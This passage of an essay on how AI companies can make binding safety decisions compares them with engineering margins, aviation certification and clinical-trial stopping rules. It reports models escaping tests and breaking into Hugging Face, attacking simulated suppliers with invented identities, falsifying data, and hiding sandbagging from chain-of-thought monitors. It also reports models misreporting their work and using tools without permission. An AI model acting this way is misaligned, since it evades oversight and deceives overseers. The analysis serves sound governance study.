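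Byrnes then imagines an AI that founds and runs a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. The task is unknown. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run Amazon's cloud-computing business, because nobody had thought of such a business. The environment is also unknown, because the AI and many other AIs would be changing it. Nobody understands such an AI well enough to predict its decisions from its parts.

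The two disagree less than this suggests. Byrnes considers rigorous engineering the bare minimum for a system that must work the first time in a new situation, and he blames OpenAI and its rivals for racing ahead without it. He suspects a useful specification would describe an AI's motives or disposition rather than its actions, but admits he doesn't know how to write one.

Achiam's proposal also suits present products better than it suits the imaginary company founder. One reader told Byrnes that much of the safety work on chatbots is writing ever longer specifications for cases such as medical advice or requests for help with a bioweapon. But a specification supplies only the requirement. AI developers have to train the model and see what it does, because they can't calculate its behaviour in advance the way an engineer can calculate a strut's strength.

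### Specifying only what must not happen

A developer might avoid most of this difficulty by listing only the outcomes it wants to prevent. Nancy Leveson, who helped assess NASA's warrant scheme, has long argued for something similar. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a matter of enforcing constraints on what a system does. On an automated train, for example, a closing door must detect anything in its path and reverse. In a chemical reactor, the cooling water must be flowing whenever the catalyst is. The engineers don't have to list everything the train or the reactor might do.

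Engineers also don't have to foresee every way a constraint might fail. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking. They add that most high-tech systems operate with unresolved technical uncertainties, which suggests that the second premise overstates how much engineers usually know.

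Byrnes replies that a list of prohibitions doesn't solve the problem, whether the AI follows its letter or its spirit. A capable AI that follows the letter will find loopholes, however long the list is. If the AI follows the spirit, the developer could replace 300 pages of prohibitions with "Don't do bad things", but nobody knows how to make an AI reliably obey that instruction either.

This reply is good when the AI has to enforce the constraint on itself, but weaker when something else enforces it. Leveson describes a high-voltage outlet behind a door that breaks the circuit when it opens. The door protects people whatever they intend, and an engineer can test it without a theory of human motives. Similarly, an AI company can run a model on a system that cannot transfer money, and check that restriction as it would check ordinary software.

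Customers pay for agents that can do things, and each new permission removes a constraint that the company could have tested. The company then relies more on the model's own behaviour. Some harms need no permissions, since a model can mislead a person by answering a question.

### What a clean test record shows

A developer that can't predict a model's behaviour can still count its failures in tests. Suppose testers run n independent trials and the model never misleads anyone. If it had a probability p of misleading someone on each trial, the probability of a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. For small values of p, the bound is roughly 3/n.

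| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million | 100 |

The last column gives upper bounds on the number of failures, and the true number could be zero. But a head of safety who hears that a model passed 3,000 tests without a failure should know that this result is compatible with 100,000 failures in public use. If one test fails, the bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so supporting a claim of one failure in a million would take about 4.7 million trials.

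Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar result by asking how confident a tester should be. A tester who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will fail within the next 1,000. To be much more confident, the tester needs good reasons from outside the test. In most engineering, those reasons come from a well-understood theory of how the design behaves, and Byrnes thinks AI lacks such a theory.

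Testing quickly becomes impractical when failures must be very rare, as in aircraft software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, gives the example of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and they could rarely afford more than ten copies.

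AI developers are better off, because they can easily run many copies of a model at once and the rates they might hope to show are less extreme. If each trial took an hour, 10,000 copies could finish 3 million trials in less than two weeks. Checking the results would be harder. At five minutes each, people would need 250,000 hours to read them, or about 125 years of full-time work for one person. A developer could have another model read them, but any kind of deception that the second model always missed would go uncounted.

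### When use differs from the tests

The 3/n bound also assumes that the tests resemble later use. Littlewood and Strigini emphasize that a program is reliable only in a particular environment. Nobody knew how to measure the "stress" that an environment puts on software, so testers could not use results from one environment to predict failures in another.

Byrnes makes the same point about AI using the example of a car that engineers have tested only on a dry indoor track, at less than 10 km/h. The car might work 99.99% of the time on that track and almost never at high speed in cold rain. Engineers who understood tyres and brakes well enough could predict this, but more laps would not reveal it. Byrnes accepts that developers could make a language model 99.99% reliable at a specific task in a specific situation, but notes that years of work have not produced one that nobody can trick.

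Some people answer that AI improves gradually, so developers can find problems by trial and error while the stakes are low. Byrnes compares this to testing whether a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere by starting with a tenth of its explosive power and working upwards. Small steps don't help if the first failure is catastrophic. Byrnes's objection is weaker for models on sale now, because next month's questions to a chatbot will mostly resemble last month's and most mistakes are recoverable. It becomes stronger each time a company gives a model new tools or uses it in a setting its testers never tried.

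Deliberate attacks weaken the bound in a different way. If one prompt in ten million gets past a model's safeguards, 3 million random trials would have about a 75% chance of missing it. An attacker who finds that prompt can use it every time and share it with others, so the failure rate among ordinary users doesn't show how much danger attackers pose. Models that recognise tests may also behave better in them than in real use, which would make even a long series of tests without a failure misleading.

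If 3,000 test prompts are rewordings of 30 situations, the trials are not independent and may provide little more evidence than 30 trials would. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be close to 10%. The results also apply only to the version of the model that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repair seems to be another long run without failures. Strictly, a company that retrains a model after finding a problem would have to restart its count of failure-free trials.

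### What OpenAI means by a safety margin

OpenAI uses the term "safety margins" in its 2026 document for regulators and explains it with an example rather than a number. The company treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. If testers couldn't tell whether a model would help a novice make a known biological weapon, the company would apply the safeguards for a model that could.

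As a related precaution, OpenAI treats a single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users may later get more out of the model with better techniques or additional software. It explains its margins under the EU code of practice in the same way.

Both practices err towards caution, as a factor of safety does. They are equivalent to raising the estimate of the load on the strut. But engineers measure a strut's load and strength in the same unit, so they can divide one by the other. A model's ability to help a terrorist and the strength of its safeguards have no common unit, so OpenAI can show that it has erred towards caution but not by how much.

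The rule would still be useful to an overseer, because a product team that wants to avoid the stronger safeguards has to rule out the need for them, and uncertainty counts against the team. However, OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. If the overseer and the product team disagree, neither can point to a result like the strut's margin of −0.035.

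The rule also concerns a model's capabilities, but the head of safety whose model misled its testers needs to know how it will behave. OpenAI has risk levels for loss of control that account for a model's ability to deceive, but it calls most of them exploratory.

Littlewood and Strigini explained in 1993 why it is hard to give any complex software the kind of safety margin used for structures. Engineers who are unsure how well their calculations match reality can design a structure for more stress than it should ever meet. A structure that withstands the greater stress should also withstand the lesser one. Software fails on particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress, so a program that handles a thousand difficult inputs may fail on an easy one. For a chatbot, nobody knows how to define a test question 1.4 times as hard as any it will meet in use.

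### How aviation certifies software without a margin

Regulators have certified the software that helps to fly modern airliners under binding requirements that don't rest on a margin. Littlewood and Strigini note that aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours excluded software faults, although it looks like a margin for the whole aircraft. The people who drafted the industry's software standard, DO-178, looked for a way to estimate the probability of software errors but found none they could trust, so they set no numerical limit.

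The current version, DO-178C, is a process standard. US and European regulators accept it as the way to show that aircraft software complies with their rules. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, the standard assumes that engineers state explicitly what the software must do, trace each requirement through to the code, and verify the result with tests that give repeatable answers. The amount of work required depends on how serious the effects of a failure could be. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that there are five levels, from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic to E for those with no effect on safety.

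An engineer can therefore object to software because part of the code can't be traced to a requirement, even if nobody can estimate how likely the software is to fail. The project team could have predicted the objection, and it doesn't depend on how cautious the engineer is. These two advantages are most of what a safety margin gives an engineer overseeing a strut, so the second premise is wrong as a general claim about engineering.

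Following the process does not guarantee that the software is safe enough. Littlewood and Strigini thought the standard's guidance fell far short of the assurance the most critical systems needed. Regulators also knew about the gap. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, a senior official at the British Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the agency could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

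### Whether AI could follow aviation

A defender of the second premise could reply that DO-178C does rest on settled knowledge of how to write, read and test conventional code. Much of that knowledge doesn't apply to machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and equipment makers, explain that a neural network's behaviour comes from its training data rather than from written requirements. People can't interpret the numbers inside the network, so they can't trace a requirement to the part that fulfils it.

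The usual measure of how thorough testing has been also does not work for neural networks. Testers of conventional software measure how much of the code their tests have run, because an untested branch might contain an error. Every input to a neural network activates all its artificial neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing about the network's behaviour.

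Aviation regulators have started with uses where a mistake matters less. In the US, the FAA agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The company described the network, the conditions it was designed for and its training data, and supplied test results. The pilot can ignore the advice, and the function is classed as level D, the second-lowest level of criticality. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will not initially allow machine learning in components at the two most critical levels.

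An international committee is writing ED-324, a process standard for machine learning. Its first version will cover only levels C and D, and only models that stop learning before installation. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026, but in October the *WG-114* web page of EUROCAE, one of the two bodies responsible, still listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December.

Like the US Navy after the loss of the Thresher, EASA is refusing to approve what it does not yet know how to certify. Manufacturers can still gain experience with less critical functions, and EASA has promised to revisit the limits as methods improve.

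A frontier developer could copy parts of this process now. It could document its training data, freeze the model it tested, and demand more evidence for uses where failure would do more harm. The last step is difficult with a general-purpose model, because people may use the same model to find a recipe or to advise a hospital. A tool that recommends altitudes has a limited set of inputs, which engineers can compare with its training data, while a chatbot accepts any text. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* lists large language models, the kind behind chatbots, among the research topics at the agency's conference in September 2026.

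The FAA also worries that ED-324 focuses too much on the process of building a model and too little on the finished model. It wants evidence about the finished model, including its expected error, how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether the training data cover all valid inputs. These demands are closer to a performance standard, and developers of frontier models would struggle most with the one about training data.

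Littlewood and Strigini report that, under guidelines in Britain's nuclear industry, a plant's designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. If the plant needed to be safer than that, the designers had to add separate protection. An AI developer could adopt the same rule for a model that nobody can fully verify. For a narrow and stable use, about 30,000 trials without a failure would support the 1-in-10,000 figure.

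To provide a safety margin, a second safeguard would have to fail for different reasons from the first. If each failed once in 10,000 times, and the failures were independent, both would fail together only once in 100 million. But in experiments where separate teams wrote programs for the same task, the programs failed together more often than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A second AI model that monitors the first may have the same weakness. A block on transferring money would work even when both models were wrong.

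## Whether a safety decision can bind when the evidence is disputed

A company that can't measure a model's safety margin still has to decide whether to release the model, often based on test results that its staff interpret differently. According to the fourth premise, a safety objection in such cases is one opinion among several, and managers may fairly overrule it.

### The case for overruling

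Suppose 5% of the models a company wants to release are unsafe. A test for deception flags 80% of the unsafe models, but also 20% of the safe ones. Among 1,000 models, it would flag 40 of the 50 unsafe ones and 190 of the 950 safe ones. A flagged model would therefore have a 40 in 230 chance of being unsafe, or about 17%.

If the head of safety stopped every flagged model, 83% of the stops would be false alarms. The chance that the first three stops were all mistaken would be about 56%. Product managers would probably dismiss the next flag, and the board might wonder why it had given one person so much power. The MIT researchers who modelled NASA's technical authority counted overcautious decisions as failures for this reason.

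A real head of safety is in a weaker position and can't prove even the 17%, because nobody knows the error rates of real alignment tests. The figures above are invented, and a developer could replace them with measured ones only after testing many models it already knew to be safe or unsafe.

Overseers have biases too. A head of safety who approves a harmful model may lose their job, but few people will complain about the benefits customers missed because a good model was delayed. Drug regulators have a similar problem, since patients harmed by a bad drug are easier to identify than patients who died waiting for a good one. People who choose to work in AI safety are probably also more worried about AI than most of their colleagues.

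A veto without reasons is especially hard to defend. If an overseer rejects a model because something about it feels wrong, the developers don't know what to change, the board can't check later whether the overseer was right, and the overseer can't learn from any mistakes. But an overseer can give reasons without a codified standard, so this is an argument for requiring reasons, not for letting managers overrule the overseer.

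### When a weak test justifies stopping

The head of safety doesn't need to think a flagged model is probably unsafe. Let H be the harm from releasing an unsafe model and D the cost of delaying a safe one. Stopping the 230 flagged models prevents 40 × H of harm and wastes 190 × D, so it is worthwhile if H is more than 4.75 times D. (If delaying an unsafe model also costs D, the figure is 5.75.)

Ten of the 770 unflagged models are unsafe, so holding back all the unflagged models as well would be worthwhile only if H were more than 76 times D. The test should change the company's decision when H is between 4.75 and 76 times D. Below that range the company should release even flagged models, and above it the company should hold every model until it has a better test.

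A manager and an overseer can agree on the 17% and still disagree about the release. Suppose a delay would cost the company $50 million, and an unsafe model would do $1 billion of harm, of which the company would pay $100 million. If the chief executive counts only the company's losses, the ratio of harm to the cost of delay is 2, and the model should be released. If the head of safety counts everyone's losses, the ratio is 20, and the model should wait. More evidence about the model might not settle this, because they disagree about whose losses matter.

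A codified standard settles some of these questions in advance. Whoever set NASA's safety factor of 1.4 had already accepted heavier spacecraft in return for a lower risk of breakage. At an AI company, neither the managers nor the safety staff have such a standard to rely on. Its absence is therefore no reason to prefer the judgement of the managers, who have more to gain from a release than the safety staff do.

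Managers who overrule the test will also tend to conclude that they were right to, even if stopping flagged models is the better policy. About five times in six, they will release a flagged model and nothing will go wrong, much as shuttles kept landing safely after losing foam. When the head of safety stops a model, nobody finds out what it would have done, so the stop will seem wasteful.

The fourth premise is therefore right that an overseer with weak evidence will often be wrong, but whether managers may fairly overrule the overseer depends on how bad the harm could be and who would suffer it.

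### Putting the burden on release

The Columbia engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe. An uncertain judgement carries more weight when the burden is reversed and the product team has to show that a model is safe. OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind for its own research in 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch models while they train or take tests with access to tools. If the monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

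The staff on duty don't have to prove that the model is dangerous, or wake an executive and persuade them. The rule makes sense because a needless pause in a training run does little harm compared with a model breaking into another company's computers. However, OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use.

A product team must be able to meet the burden of proof. If no evidence could ever be enough, the company would hold back all 1,000 models in the example to stop 50. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. (Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.) OpenAI aspires to turn these documents into full safety cases, but doubts they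 can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers often have to decide whether to stop a trial while the evidence is still uncertain. In many large trials, a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians reviews the results as they come in. The researchers running the trial usually can't see which treatment is doing better, so their hopes for a treatment can't affect how they care for patients.

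Before the trial starts, the committee and the researchers agree on how strong the evidence must be to stop early. They need a strict rule because repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a treatment has no effect, a single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating one. Five tests during the trial raise that chance to about 14%.

A common solution, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, requires much stronger evidence at early checks than at later ones. With five evenly spaced checks, the first result must be so extreme that chance would produce it only about five times in a million. By the last check, the threshold has loosened to about 4%, and the overall chance of a false alarm stays at 5%. Many trials use a looser boundary for harm than for benefit, because doctors need less proof to stop giving a dangerous drug than to recommend a new one.

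These rules can work even when expert opinion points the other way. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting them to prevent deaths. A large American trial stopped giving two of the drugs in 1989, after many more patients had died on them than on a placebo. The published results listed 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on the placebo.

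The committee can usually only recommend stopping, and the trial's sponsor or steering committee decides. The committee can also use its judgement when a result crosses a boundary. But a sponsor that ignored its recommendation would have to explain itself to ethics committees and regulators, despite having accepted a written rule before seeing the data.

An AI company could likewise set a threshold before anyone tests its next model. For example, the head of safety and the product team could agree to delay the model if it misleads testers in more than two of 500 runs. The number would be partly arbitrary, but the product team would have accepted it before knowing whether its model would pass.

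A developer can keep adjusting a model and retesting it until it passes. The company could limit this by reserving some tests for a single final check. Alignment tests also change from one model to the next, often with good reason, since a model may have learned to pass the old ones. But nobody knows what pass mark to set for a test that has never been run. A clinical trial has a placebo group for comparison, while the nearest equivalent for a new model is its predecessor.

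### Temporary holds and written overrides

A short hold for retesting reduces the delay that false alarms cause. Suppose the company holds each flagged model for two weeks and gives it a second test that is as accurate as the first but makes independent errors. The second test would flag 32 of the 40 unsafe models and 38 of the 190 safe ones. The head of safety would then have to impose a longer stop on 70 models instead of 230, and 46% of those stops would be correct, up from 17%.

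The other 160 models would have failed the first test and passed the second. Eight of them, or 5%, would be unsafe, which is the same rate as before any testing. Passing the second test therefore only cancels out the first result, and a product team shouldn't present it as proof that the first was wrong. If both tests can be fooled in the same way, passing the second is even weaker evidence.

A hold needs an end date and a question that the extra time is meant to answer. Otherwise the product team can wait for the overseer to give up, or the overseer can turn the hold into a veto by never ending it.

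Companies can also require managers to write down why they are overriding an objection. This requirement is only a duty to consult unless the board must approve the override before it takes effect. Telling the board after the release would be a much weaker check.

Written records could also protect the overseer's reputation. Suppose an overseer judges that a model has a 17% chance of being unsafe, and that this is too high given the possible harm. If the estimate is sound, such models will turn out to be safe about five times out of six, and an overseer who had simply called them unsafe would look foolish. Recording the probability and the reasoning avoids this, because a false alarm doesn't refute either. The board could compare such estimates with what happened, although a company that releases a few models a year would need a long time to learn much from them.

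### What AI companies decided in 2026

Four decisions in August and September 2026 show how much of this developers were doing in practice.

| Decision | Who decided | Main evidence | Written criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training (announced 18 August) | OpenAI named no individual. Its chief executive defended the pause | A break-in by its models and signs that Astra could carry out serious cyberattacks | Partly. A Critical model needs safeguards during development |
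| Anthropic sees no need to pause (14 August) | Probably its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve its Risk Reports | A 186-page report on its safeguards | Its own policy, which sets no numerical limit on risk |
| OpenAI clears GPT-6 Astra (1 September) | OpenAI named no individual. Its framework leaves the decision to the leadership | Better alignment results than the previous model, and new safeguards | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
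| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | OpenAI named no individual. Its head of safety systems gave the reasons | Worse results than GPT-6 Astra for honesty and for staying within instructions | A "bar" with no stated level |

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Then OpenAI found that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra, which was not involved in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required.

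OpenAI went further, pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It also held back its largest planned run while it trained smaller ones to gather more evidence of alignment. OpenAI said this approach extended beyond the existing framework. No codified standard required the company to accept what it called great cost and delays, so its decision is evidence against the strong form of the argument.

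OpenAI's pause is weaker evidence that safety staff had binding authority, because executives seem to have wanted it, or at least to have accepted it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if its models' capabilities outstripped its safety work. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, gave another possible reason, which was that more researchers would have left without a pause. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had recently left, and so had Joshua Achiam, who had called for detailed specifications. If Freedman is right, the staff had some power because they were hard to replace, regardless of what authority the framework gave them.

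OpenAI published no condition for ending its hold on the largest run. It restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to its announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026). The announcement doesn't specify how much evidence of alignment was enough, so outsiders can't tell whether the run passed a test or the company decided it had waited long enough.

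Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests, after someone accidentally gave them internet access. But Anthropic concluded that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its report, and it did not pause until November. Both companies could have been right, since their models and safeguards differed, but without a shared test nobody could show that Anthropic's safeguards met a requirement that OpenAI's had failed. Axios noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to keep releasing models.

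### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI cleared Astra on 1 September and released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra. By then the company had concluded that the model did reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It initially limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and added monitors that could stop the model during use.

The results below come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on its new model. Most of the alignment evidence compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

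| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a second model that had blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

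These are large improvements, and OpenAI built the first two tests only after it finished training the model. The planted targets recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI did not train Astra on copies of that test. A product manager could reasonably argue that the new model was safer than the one customers were already using.

The head of safety could have cited plenty of evidence on the other side. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulated environment. In 60 of 499 runs, the model went outside the task to attack simulated open-source software suppliers, sometimes inventing identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still attacked suppliers in two of 500 runs. Astra often noted that the environment might be fake, and the institute couldn't tell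 whether it would have behaved the same way in a real one.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But in 41% of Apollo's samples at one high reasoning-effort setting, and in 51% at the maximum setting, Astra wrote that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

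If Astra was as willing as Sol to falsify data but held back whenever it noticed a test, it would have had to notice in more than 99% of runs to bring the rate down from 36% to 0.17%. It mentioned being tested in at most about half of Apollo's samples. Either the model really had improved on this task, or it usually recognised the test without writing that down.

OpenAI had trouble ruling out the second possibility because Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Models like Astra write out a chain of thought before they answer, and monitors check it for signs of bad intentions. When OpenAI told Sol and Astra to give wrong answers on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so, a monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform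 covertly.

This also affects the coding result in the table, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour in those tasks by judging the model's chain of thought. Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 might therefore reflect worse detection. Two other findings count against that explanation. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test. In separate tests, a monitor that saw only the models' actions judged Astra more accurately than Sol.

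Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued after the release that the results were consistent with a model that still cared mainly about its score but expected graders to catch more kinds of cheating. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, replied that the improvements came from general techniques OpenAI had been developing since long before the break-in. Chen also accepted that a model's awareness that it is being tested makes alignment hard to measure. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

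The two sides agreed about most of the numbers but disagreed about how to interpret a zero, which both explanations predict. The requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk could not settle that disagreement, so the decision depended on who had the power to interpret the requirement. At OpenAI, the leadership has that power, and the announcements don't mention any objection from the safety staff.

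OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses in its ability to monitor models "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. This would be a stopping rule if OpenAI had fixed the limit as a number in advance, but the system card doesn't give one. The company could still choose the limit after seeing how its next model scores.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

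OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But researchers raised concerns during internal testing, and the company cancelled the release on 28 September (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Wall Street Journal).

OpenAI shelved a model that "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had got worse in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

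The case resembles the hypothetical one in which the head of safety wants to delay a model that misled its testers, except that this model was not released. It differs from OpenAI's 2025 launch of its sycophantic update because here the safety staff had measurements that supported their position.

Those measurements compared the new model with the previous one, so they needed no absolute standard. A rule that each model must be at least as honest as the last would give an overseer a shared test and some protection from the charge that a decision reflected only personal caution. The rule would also be easy to set in advance. Its main weakness is that it can only be as demanding as its starting point, and Sol, the starting point here, did poorly on several of these tests.

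OpenAI doesn't seem to have applied such a rule consistently. It released GPT-6 Astra because its alignment scores had improved, even though the model was harder to monitor than Sol. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a more capable model than GPT-6 Astra, because two alignment scores had fallen. The company may be right to care more about honesty than about monitoring, although a model's honesty is hard to check if the model is hard to monitor. If the company decides which declines matter only after seeing the results, a product team can always argue that the latest decline doesn't matter.

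Jain represented the decision publicly, but that doesn't show who made it. OpenAI's framework leaves such decisions to the leadership, and neither news report mentions an executive who wanted to launch. The researchers' concerns clearly influenced the outcome, but the researchers had binding authority only if they could have stopped the release against the leadership's wishes.

The delay may also have done OpenAI unusually little harm. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, so customers already had a strong model, and OpenAI could move on to developing a better one. In the earlier example's terms, a small D makes it easier to obey a weak test. The head of safety would have had a harder time delaying GPT-6.1 Astra if a rival had just taken the lead and OpenAI had no other model to compete with it.

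## Whether safety staff are separate enough from the teams that build the product

The head of safety at an AI company works with the people whose model is waiting for release, probably has much the same training, and may own shares that lose value if the release is late. According to the fifth premise, a company can't fix this, because only an insider would be competent to oversee the work, and an insider wouldn't be independent.

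*Independence and Safety*, an excerpt from Koopman's book about self-driving taxis, defines a safety review as independent if the reviewers are competent and have no substantive incentive to reach a particular conclusion. Without the competence requirement, a company that wanted approval could pick reviewers who wouldn't notice problems. By this definition, a competent former colleague of a model's builders could review it independently if they had nothing to gain from the outcome.

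At least four kinds of independence matter here, and shared technical training threatens only some of them.

| Kind of independence | How an overseer loses it | Does shared training threaten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | The overseer's boss also runs the project | No |
| Funding | The project pays for the overseer's work, or the overseer profits from a release | No |
| Career prospects | The overseer's next job depends on people in the project | Indirectly. In a small field, the same few companies hire most of the experts |
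| Methods | The overseer can't reach a result without the builder's data, tools and assumptions | Yes. People who learned the same techniques may overlook the same problems |

Formal standards tend to focus on who reviewers report to. Under ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, some reviewers need only be someone other than whoever did the work, while others must come from outside the team or the department. Koopman points out that a reviewer in another department may still hold a few million dollars in stock options that become worthless if the product is late.

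### NASA's safety offices before Columbia

After the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA created a new safety office at headquarters but did not make its safety staff financially independent. Four years later the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, found that the safety offices at NASA's field centres still got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. NASA had not centralised the funding by 2003, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. Programmes bought safety work from the centres, so the safety experts' livelihoods depended on the programmes they were supposed to check.

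At Johnson Space Center in Houston, one person held four roles. This person was chief of the centre's shuttle safety division, managed safety for the shuttle programme, advised the programme's manager, and ran a review for headquarters of the safety preparations before each launch. The last role required an independent assessment of the person's own work.

If anything, the safety staff knew too little. None of these problems arose because they had the same education as the engineers. The Board said safety staff had to either rubber-stamp the programme's analyses or argue in meetings against people who almost always had more information and more capacity to analyse it. NASA had transferred much of its safety work to contractors during the 1990s and lost in-house expertise. Concern about competence also helps explain why NASA moved technical authority back among its working engineers in 2006.

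### A separate organisation with equal expertise

The Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the US Air Force, is the best example of an overseer that is both competent and independent. In 2003 it had about 2,200 technical staff, 70% of them with a master's degree or a doctorate. They followed each rocket from its design requirements to the analysis after its flight, and had their own laboratories and engineering models. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered them free of any pressure over cost or schedule. They had much the same training as the rockets' builders but could reach results without the builders' calculations.

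The Board credited this work with the gap between the Air Force's 2.9% failure rate and the commercial sector's 14.6%, but the comparison does not control for other differences between the two groups. They may have flown different rockets, and new designs generally fail more often than proven ones. The Air Force may also have paid for more testing of every kind, which would have lowered its failure rate even without the corporation.

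The Board gave no launch counts, either. Two failures in 69 launches and six in 41 would produce those percentages, and with numbers that small, chance could explain part of the gap. The figures also come from a briefing at a 2002 Aerospace Corporation forum, so Aerospace seems to have supplied the evidence for the value of its own oversight.

The organisation is better evidence than the percentages because it shows that experts can have the same skills as the builders but a different employer, different funding and their own equipment. The Air Force made this possible by paying for a second group of experts. No customer of an AI company seems to pay for anything comparable.

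### Safety work that is also product work

Safety work and product work are harder to separate in AI than in rocketry. A stronger strut usually makes a spacecraft heavier, so the tradeoff between safety and weight is easy to see. One standard way to train a chatbot is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. This makes the chatbot both less likely to insult its users and better at doing what they ask, so a product team would want to train it this way even if nobody cared about safety.

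The researchers who design a safeguard may also judge whether it works. In the dispute over GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI's head of alignment credited the company's training techniques for the model's better results. This may well be true, and few people were better informed, but someone in that job would find it harder than an outsider to conclude that the techniques had failed.

Some safety tests also fail to separate safety from general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of dozens of language models on tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model. The score captured about three quarters of the variation in those results. The paper then measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking by capability. The correlation was about 80% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models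 repeat common misconceptions, and for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. It was much weaker for tests of social bias. On a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, the more capable models generally scored worse because they knew more.

A company could therefore build a more capable model, see its TruthfulQA score rise, and report progress on safety without doing any safety work. If managers judged the safety team by such scores, the team would also benefit whenever the product team made the model more capable.

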